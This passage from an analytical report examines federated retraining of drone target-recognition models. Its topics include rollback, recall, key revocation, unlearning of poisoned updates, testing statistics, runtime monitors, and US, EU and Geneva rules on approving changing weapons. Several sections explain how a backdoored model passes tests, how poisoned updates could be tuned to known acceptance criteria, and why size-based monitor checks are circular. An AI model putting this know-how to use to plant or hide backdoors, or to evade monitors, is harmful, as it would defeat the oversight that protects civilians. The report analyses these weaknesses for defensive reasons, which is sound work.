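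The remedy is to reissue version 12's weights as version 14. The Update Framework requires the version number to rise on the signed list, not on the model file, so the approver can sign a new list that names the old file, and vehicles will accept it as newer. A vehicle that has kept the old file needs to receive only the new lists, which take kilobytes instead of megabytes. On a poor link, this could decide whether a recall gets through, which is a good reason to store the last good version on every vehicle.

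The IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body, uses a similar rising number to stop malicious actors from reverting a device "against the policies of the relevant authority". Under that wording, the authority itself can still revert a device to an earlier version. The draft also allows the number to be a date and time, which could help two aggregators that have lost contact and so can't agree on the next number.

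Reissuing old weights under a new version number can cause the aggregator to discount updates incorrectly. If it measures staleness by version number, a client that left with version 12 returns with a staleness of two, although the current version 14 has the same weights. The polynomial discount described earlier then gives its update a weight of 0.58, while an update trained from the faulty version 13 gets 0.71. The log should therefore record that versions 12 and 14 are the same model, and the aggregator should use that record when it calculates staleness.

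Apertis' *System updates and rollback*, written for a Linux system for embedded devices, says that a device technicians can't easily reach should return by itself to a known-good state after a failed installation. A vehicle should therefore raise its minimum version number only after the new model has started and passed a self-check. If it raises the number earlier and the new model fails, it may have no working version that it is allowed to run.

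### Recalling a bad version

Suppose 40 vehicles are running a bad version, and each has an even chance of making contact on any given day. After $d$ days, the expected number still running it is

$$40 \times 0.5^d$$

| Days after the recall | Vehicles expected to run the bad version | Chance that at least one still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 72% |
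| 7 | 0.3 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |

The recall reaches most of the fleet quickly, but the commander must wait ten days to be about 95% sure that it has reached every vehicle. In the table, every vehicle has the same chance of contact each day. If 30 vehicles instead have a 60% chance and ten have a 20% chance, the average is still 50%, but about seven vehicles still run the bad version after three days, and about one does after ten. Jamming tends to be worst near the enemy, so the last vehicles to get the recall may be the ones most likely to meet a target.

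The commander also needs to know which vehicles these are. In Uptane, each computer signs a report of its installed version with its own key. If a report is missing, the vehicle may be flying with the bad version, sitting on the ground or lost.

Vehicles could pass a recall notice to one another, so a drone that returned to base for an hour could spread it to neighbours that have no link to the base. Each receiver checks the approver's signature, so a hostile vehicle can't forge a notice, though it can withhold one. If the neighbours already hold the replacement file, only the notice has to be sent, and it is small enough for a brief contact.

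### When a version expires

An expiry date can take effect while a vehicle is disconnected. In The Update Framework, however, expiry dates apply to the signed lists. An expired list stops a client from accepting an update, but the software already on the machine keeps working. Operators who want vehicles to stop using an old model would have to add their own rule.

Such a rule also affects vehicles running a good version. Suppose a version expires after three days without contact, and each contact renews it. With the even chance of contact used above, an average of five of the 40 vehicles will be past the limit at any time. A seven-day limit reduces this to 0.3, but it lets a cut-off vehicle use a bad version for up to a week.

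What the vehicle does at expiry therefore matters as much as the date. One option is to fall back to the checkpoint saved after central training, which must be stored on the vehicle and already fine-tuned for the task. In the laboratory experiments by Baxter and by Perifanis and Pavlidis, federated rounds added only a little accuracy to the central model, so falling back would lose little. The loss would be greater if the fleet had since learned to recognise a new enemy vehicle. If the central checkpoint contains a backdoor, the fallback restores it.

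Switching models in flight is itself risky. A tracker may lose its target when the detector changes, and a drone that navigates by camera could lose its way if recognition stops. It is safer to check the model's expiry date before takeoff and launch only with a version that stays valid past the planned return.

On longer missions, expiry could limit what the vehicle does instead of shutting down its model. A reconnaissance drone could keep reporting what it sees but mark each report as coming from an expired version. An armed drone could keep observing but lose permission to attack. This resembles the failsafe that Hellander describes for a lost link, in which a drone continues a bounded task, returns, holds its position or lands. Setting separate limits for each function seems a better compromise than one rule for all of them, because a doubtful report does less harm than a doubtful attack.

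All these rules depend on a trustworthy clock. An enemy can set a vehicle's clock far ahead to make every version appear to have expired, or set it back to keep an old version in use. Uptane warns against using GPS as a secure time source because attackers often fake the civilian signal. A battery-backed clock on board is accurate enough for time limits measured in days if the ground crew sets it correctly.

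### Revoking a captured vehicle's keys

A captured vehicle normally holds a private key for signing its own reports and updates, and public keys for checking new versions. An enemy can't sign anything with the public keys, but can use the private key to impersonate the vehicle, as Sabo and colleagues showed with a copied key.

With an aggregator, the operator can revoke the captured drone's key quickly by removing it from the aggregator's list, and no other vehicle needs to do anything. In peer training, every vehicle keeps its own list, so the revocation spreads no faster than a recall. If each of 40 other vehicles has a 50% chance of contact each day, about five would still accept the captured drone's updates after three days.

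Revocation is much harder if vehicles share a secret key, for example to decrypt new models. Capturing one vehicle then exposes the models sent to all of them, and the owner has to replace the key on every vehicle. Uptane recommends a different signing key for each computer. It also warns that computers limited to partial verification have no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key, because they don't process the root role's list. The computer that loads the model should therefore perform full verification.

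In the worst case, an attacker steals enough root keys to produce the required number of signatures. The Update Framework describes safe recovery from this as nearly impossible and advises delivering new keys by a separate route. Root keys should never be kept on a vehicle or at a command post that the enemy might overrun.

### How later versions inherit a bad update

Cancelling a captured drone's key stops new updates from it, but its earlier updates remain in the shared model. If the drone contributed a poisoned update to version 12, every version built on version 12 also contains the effect, so going back from version 15 to version 13 wouldn't remove it.

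To find the last clean version, the operator needs a provenance record listing each version's parent, the updates that went into it and the machines that sent them. Scaleout's brochure says its log stores each version's "session lineage" and the hash of its compute package, the bundle of training code. These would help trace a version's history, but the hash covers only the code, not the images. The operator also needs to estimate when the enemy took control, which could have been before the day the drone disappeared.

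Subtracting only the bad update is a problem because honest clients trained on the poisoned model afterwards, so their updates depend on it. In a simple example, one weight has a best value of 1.00, honest training closes half the remaining gap in each round, and a poisoned update lowers the weight by 0.40 in version 12.

| Version | Without the poisoned update | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
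| 12 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.975 | 0.875 |

Adding 0.40 back to version 14 gives 1.275, which is further from the clean value of 0.975 than the poisoned model was. The correction overshoots because the honest clients had already repaired most of the damage. Subtracting the poisoned update should work better for a backdoor in a head on a frozen backbone, where clean training hardly changes the response to the trigger.

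Subtraction also requires the aggregator to have stored each client's updates. Storing 50 rounds of updates from ten clients takes about 3.4 gigabytes at 6.7 megabytes per update, or 26 megabytes in total if the clients train only the doodle classifier's head. Secure aggregation rules out subtraction because it hides the individual updates from the aggregator.

### What federated unlearning can remove

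Federated unlearning means removing a client's or a dataset's influence from a shared model. The field grew largely out of privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and distinguishes exact from approximate methods.

Exact unlearning, which means retraining without the unwanted data, offers the strongest guarantee that the data no longer affects the model. If version 11 is saved and known to be clean, the fleet can restart training from there instead of from the central checkpoint. Repeating 20 rounds would take 20 to 80 hours at the one to four hours per round that Li, Bhujel and colleagues measured on Raspberry Pi computers.

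Missing data may be a bigger obstacle to retraining than time. Vehicles lost since version 11 can't retrain, and the survivors may have deleted their old footage to save space. Training on the ground reduces this problem because ground nodes can keep the labelled pictures after a drone is lost. Without the original data, the fleet can still train a clean successor to version 11, but the new model may lack some of what the honest vehicles had learned.

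Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, usually by further training or by changing its weights directly. It takes less compute than retraining but doesn't guarantee the same result. A small remaining influence from the removed data may be acceptable for privacy, but it could still be enough for a backdoor to work. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test whether the backdoor is gone.

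The conditions that make unlearning necessary in a fleet also make it difficult. Ng and colleagues point out that extra rounds of correction use bandwidth, that clients that have left are hard to deal with, and that removing a client with rare data can harm the model disproportionately. They also warn that attackers may send poisoned updates or replay old information during recovery. A hostile client could request the deletion of honest data to weaken the model, so only the approving authority should be able to order unlearning in a military fleet.

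If a backdoor is suspected, reissuing the last clean version under a new number and retraining from there is safer than approximate unlearning. Approximate unlearning is more useful as a temporary measure, when the last clean version is so old that going back to it would remove a capability the unit needs now.

A vehicle that was out of contact during the recovery can reintroduce the poisoned update. Suppose it left with version 14 and returns after the fleet has gone back to version 11's weights. Under FedAsync, the aggregator would mix all the vehicle's weights, including whatever version 14 inherited from the captured drone, into the clean model. A staleness discount would reduce the contamination but not prevent it. Each update therefore has to identify the version it started from, and the aggregator has to reject any update that started from a withdrawn version. The vehicle can still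 use its pictures to contribute an update by retraining on them from the clean model.

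## Can a model that keeps changing be tested and approved for military use?

Testers have to show that each new version of a model works well enough before an officer approves it, and if the fleet retrains every week, they have only a week to do so. Approval looks feasible if each version stays fixed after its release and only a small part of the network changes between versions, because testers can then reuse some of their earlier evidence. They still can't rule out a backdoor, and they can't measure the accuracy of a model that changes in flight. Armed forces publish few test records, so these conclusions are based mostly on arithmetic and official rules.

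### How many trials a version needs

Let a trial be one pass over one vehicle, and a failure a wrong identification. If a version fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true failure rate $p$ is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ = 3,000 trials is just under 5%, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.1%. For other values of $n$, the limit at this confidence level is approximately $3/n$.

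| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Days at 50 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 600 |

One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%, and five failures raise it to 0.35%. A fleet that runs 50 trials a day and issues a new version every week collects 350 trials per version. Even if none of them fails, they show only that the failure rate is below about 0.9%.

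Video makes it easy to overstate the number of trials. Thirty passes over a truck, with 100 frames from each, give 3,000 pictures, but frames from the same pass tend to be right or wrong together. If $m$ frames come from each pass and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the 3,000 frames are worth roughly

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With $m$ = 100 and $\rho$ = 0.5, that is 59, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

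The limit also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, the limit for snow is 1%, and if none did, the test supports no limit for snow. A model that correctly identifies a particular air-defence vehicle in all 20 test pictures could still miss one in eight pictures of that vehicle. Sensor quality is also a condition. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish doctoral dissertation, describes a study of sonar images in which models failed because the sensor data were poor.

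Frequent retraining also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. If a developer submits ten versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, and each gets 3,000 fresh trials, the chance that at least one gets through without a failure is 40%. With a new version every week for a year, it is 93%. If the test uses the same pictures every time instead, a developer who adjusts the training after each score gradually fits the model to those pictures, and the score stops predicting how the model will do on others.

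### What carries over when only the head changes

If the fleet retrains only the head, much of the earlier test evidence still applies. Tests of the camera and the airframe remain valid, and because the network stays the same size, so do measurements of its speed, memory and power use. The frozen backbone still produces the same features for a given picture, so a tester can store the features of the old test pictures and run each new head on them in seconds. For a network like the doodle classifier, the features of 3,000 pictures take up about 15 megabytes.

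A tester can also work out which old answers could not have changed. Let $h$ be a picture's features and $\Delta w_a$ and $\Delta b_a$ the changes in class $a$'s weights and constant. The lead of class $a$ over class $b$ then changes by at most

$$\lVert \Delta w_a - \Delta w_b\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert + |\Delta b_a - \Delta b_b|$$

For example, if the features have length 10, the weight term has length 0.15 and the constants stay the same, the lead changes by at most 1.5. If that limit applies to every other class, a picture on which "truck" led each of them by 2.0 keeps its answer. If a vehicle recorded these leads and feature lengths during a flight trial, testers could decide which identifications from that flight still count, even if the video wasn't kept.

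This argument fails for an adapter inside the backbone, because the features change and the tester has to start again from the images. The argument also covers only individual identifications. If a changed identification makes the drone turn left instead of right, everything it films afterwards is different, and testing that requires a new flight.

Comparing two versions on unlabelled footage, as in shadow mode, gives a less exact check that works for any kind of update. When the new version is wrong about an object, either the old version was wrong too or the two disagreed. So

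$$\text{failure rate of new} \le \text{failure rate of old} + \text{rate of disagreement}$$

If version 12 passed 3,000 trials without a failure, and version 13 then agrees with it in 3,000 fresh trials under the same conditions, version 13's failure rate is below about 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence. The confidence is lower than 95% because two 95% limits both have to hold, one on version 12's failure rate and one on how often the two versions disagree.

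The limit loosens each time a new version is compared only with the one before it. After ten such comparisons it is 1.1%, and the confidence that all eleven limits hold may be as low as 45%. Comparing every new version with the last fully tested one avoids this build-up. But a federated update that teaches the model something will cause disagreements between the versions, so this check works best for the least important updates.

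### Why a backdoored model can pass

A model with a backdoor can pass all these tests. If the trigger is a white square on the turret, and one tank in 100,000 happens to have one, then 3,000 trials on ordinary tanks have about a 3% chance of including even one such tank. The tester can truthfully claim that the model fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases under ordinary conditions, but that claim does not cover the conditions after the enemy paints the square on all its tanks.

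More trials of the same kind hardly help. Testers have to search for the trigger, for example by having a computer find the smallest pattern that makes the model assign many different pictures to one class. An unusually small pattern for one class is suspicious. A clean result rules out only the kinds of pattern the computer tried, which may not include a particular netting seen from a particular angle.

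Even a model that has not been poisoned can be sensitive to small changes in its input. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that such changes can substantially alter a statistical system's output (Defense News, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). A good test result for a truck at noon is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform on the same truck at dusk than an engineer used to ordinary software might expect. Chapa also urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit the system's decisions afterwards.

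### What the military and aviation rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. Under the directive, any change to a weapon after its initial operational testing requires new verification and testing, including a regression test, which reruns earlier tests to check that the change hasn't damaged a safety feature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this applies to changes caused by machine learning. An autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially.

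Every retrained version therefore needs some testing, but not necessarily new senior approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a programme office has wide discretion when two versions differ only in the model's head.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Defense News still cited the 2023 text on 16 September, and no replacement was publicly known by early December.

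The argument over the update is partly about testing. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS argues for a broader definition, under which software that finds and selects targets is itself a weapon system. On that view, retraining a recognition model at a ground node would change a weapon even if no drone were modified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

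Programmes do not always follow the existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring after release is the only way to find out whether a failure rate measured on a test range still holds in the field, and it is hard to do for vehicles that are often out of contact.

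The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI and calls for assurance throughout a system's life. Ongoing assurance suits a model with many versions better than a single test before service would, but it leaves open how much testing each version needs.

Civil aviation distinguishes more clearly between fixed models and those that keep learning. In March 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued guidance for models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. It excludes models that learn in operation. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications to build on that work. The joint industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, also starts from models trained before they enter service.

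Ground training can meet this condition because each version stays fixed from its release until the next one replaces it, so testers can treat it like any other new model. On-board training meets it only if the vehicle keeps using the old weights and sends the new ones away for testing. If the vehicle switches to its own new weights in flight, it is running a model that the earlier tests did not cover.

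### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that improves as hospitals collect more data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

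In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out the method for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, and state in advance where the scans will come from, who will label them and what share of strokes the new version has to catch. A version that passes can go to hospitals. If the maker wants the software to find tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that changes the device's intended use.

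The right-hand column of this table is an invented example of how the same structure could apply to a drone's detector.

| Part of the plan | Medical device | Drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Retraining for new scanners | Retraining the head on the existing list of target types |
| Method | Sources of data, labelling, tests, pass marks, release | Two people label each picture; 300 fresh trials per terrain with no civilian vehicle reported as a target; a full test every tenth version |
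| Risks | Harm from missed strokes and false alarms | Harm to civilians, missed threats, poisoned updates |

A military plan would have to settle several things that a hospital can take for granted. Doctors often learn later whether a patient had a stroke, but a drone crew may never find out what was under a camouflage net. The plan therefore needs a rule for pictures that nobody can label with confidence. Leaving them out makes the test easier than battlefield conditions, so counting them as failures is safer, though harsh.

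Someone other than the training team should hold the test pictures and regularly replace some of them. Otherwise the models will gradually fit the test, and a ground node under enemy control could train its poisoned updates to pass it. An enemy who knows from the plan that a version passes automatically if it makes no errors on civilian vehicles can also build a backdoor that causes errors on tanks instead. Military software is more likely than hospital software to have an opponent studying its acceptance criteria, so a military plan could reasonably keep some tests secret and leave the final release decision to a person.

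The plan should also require full approval for any new target type, kind of terrain or sensor, and for any change to the backbone. Advance approval would therefore mostly speed up small improvements. It would exclude the most valuable updates, such as one that teaches the fleet to recognise an enemy vehicle it has never seen. One unit could use such an update sooner under a temporary approval, with a person checking every identification of the new vehicle.

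The Pentagon already applies part of this idea to weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memorandum reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Officials are to reuse test data and earlier approvals, and may grant temporary approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports a revised memorandum in November 2026, probably a corrected version of the first.

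The announcement does not define a material change. An engineer can compare parts lists for two versions of a gun or a radio jammer, but two versions of a detector can have the same file size, layers and camera and still classify the same ambulance differently because their weights differ. If armed forces applied this rule to learned models, "configuration" would have to include the weights, and developers should have to show that new weights create no new risk. Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk, which is fair but makes them more likely to approve doubtful cases.

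### What a runtime monitor can catch

Runtime assurance limits what any version of the model can do, which reduces the need to test every version. A simple program monitors the vehicle and, when the learned part is about to break a fixed rule, switches control to a simple backup, such as an autopilot that climbs or turns for home. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly because both are short and neither learns. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a related system that takes over from the pilot and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

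A boundary shows how it works. The monitor has to act early enough for the drone to stop, so it needs the distance

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the boundary, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the braking. Tom's Hardware gives a speed of around 20 metres per second for Scaleout's Arctic test. With a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a drone at that speed needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A monitor that takes over at 60 metres keeps the drone inside the boundary whatever the detector reports. The calculation contains nothing about the model's weights, so the evidence for it carries over in full to every later version.

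Wrong identifications are much harder to catch, because the monitor needs a trustworthy measurement to compare with the model's answer. It can get position from a navigation receiver and height from an altimeter, but no simple instrument can confirm that a vehicle is a tank.

Size looks like a promising check, since a car is shorter than a tank. However, Tom's Hardware also describes how Scaleout's software can estimate distance without a depth sensor, by combining the object's size in the picture with its known real size. The formula is

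$$D = \frac{fS}{s}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $S$ the real length of the object and $s$ its length in the picture. Take a car 4.5 metres long at a distance of 300 metres. With $f$ = 1,000, it covers 15 pixels. If the model takes it for a tank 7 metres long, the software puts it 467 metres away. A monitor that uses this distance to check the object's size gets 7 metres, which appears to confirm that it is a tank. The check is circular because the distance already depends on the identification.

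With a laser rangefinder, or with the drone's height and camera angle over flat ground, the monitor would find a distance of 300 metres and a length of 4.5 metres, and it could block the attack. This check catches a car mistaken for a tank, but not a dummy tank of the right size or an ambulance built on the same chassis as an armoured carrier. A second recognition model could catch some of these, but it isn't simple or fully verifiable, and it may make the same errors as the first.

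A monitor can still limit the harm from a wrong identification. It can block any attack outside an area that a commander has checked for civilians, near a hospital on a stored map, after a set time, or beyond a set number of strikes. These limits depend on correct information about the area, which can become outdated as civilians move.

The remaining safeguard is a person who looks at the picture, which requires a working link and enough time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation fast enough. Vasankari proposes that people actively support the machine instead of only overseeing it. For a small fleet, better support might mean showing the operator which model version produced the identification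 and how often that version has misidentified similar objects.

### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't define "new". If every retrained head counts as a new weapon, a fleet that gets a new version every week needs 52 legal reviews a year. If none does, a state could review a harmless early version and then use a very different one without another review.

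In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes existing weapons when a modification alters their function, and weapons modified after passing a review. Read literally, the second category covers every software update. The function criterion in the first category is more workable and closer to the US directive, where the criterion is whether a change is substantial.

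State practice is hard to establish because few governments publish their reviews. The US has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. In its memorandum, the Pentagon expects lawyers to review counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and to share completed reviews. That is quick for a new weapon, but Project AMMO appears to need only about five days for an entire model update, so a full review of each version would take longer than producing it.

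The Australian lawyer Damian Copeland argues for a functional review, which compares the tasks a weapon performs by itself with the legal duties of the people who would otherwise perform them. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out in 2017 that a weapon that continues to learn after deployment may change so much that its original review no longer covers it.

For a detector on an armed drone, a sensible division might look like this.

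| Change | New technical tests? | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same targets | Yes | Not if the errors that matter legally stay within the reviewed limits |
| A new target type | Yes | Yes |
| The same model in a town instead of a desert | Yes, in towns | Probably, because there are more civilians |
| Retraining and switching weights in flight | Nobody can test the final weights beforehand | The review would have to cover every model that could result |

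The first row depends on measuring the right errors. A new version might cut the overall failure rate from 2% to 1% while the share of ambulances reported as armoured carriers rises from 0.1% to 1%. An engineer who looks only at the overall rate would call that an improvement, but a lawyer would object because the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants concerns errors like the misreported ambulances. A legal review should therefore set limits for particular errors, and the approving officer should check each version against them. Lawyers could also review a change control plan once, so that versions within it need no further legal review.

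Even if a detector correctly identifies 300 out of 300 pictures of ambulances, the test shows only that its error rate is below about 1%. The law does not specify an acceptable error rate. It also requires commanders to take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Both duties depend on the place and time of the attack, and a detector's test score does not measure either.

### The Geneva talks

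States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that in 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

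Late changes to the text affected the parts most relevant to testing. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* adds that this took about 15 hours behind closed doors on the last day, in early September, and that each of the two delegations had around ten lawyers, twice as many as others. Both accounts rely on the Post, which based its description of the meeting on three people familiar with it.

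By contrast, Tom's Hardware reports that the group found human judgment and control necessary to comply with the laws of war. The accounts are compatible, since a text can require human control in general without requiring a person to check each target. But the lost words would have mattered for learned models. A duty to operate reliably raises the question of how many trials support a claim of reliability. A duty to operate predictably would be difficult to meet with a drone that changes its own weights in flight.

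The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November and ended early on the 21st. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

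The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that uses a fixed, tested model against military vehicles could probably be restricted rather than banned. One that retrains its model mid-mission would be hard to defend as predictable, even if its accuracy were improving.

The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one state can block new rules. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, including Article 36 for the states bound by it. Each government will have to decide for itself how much a model can change before it needs another review.
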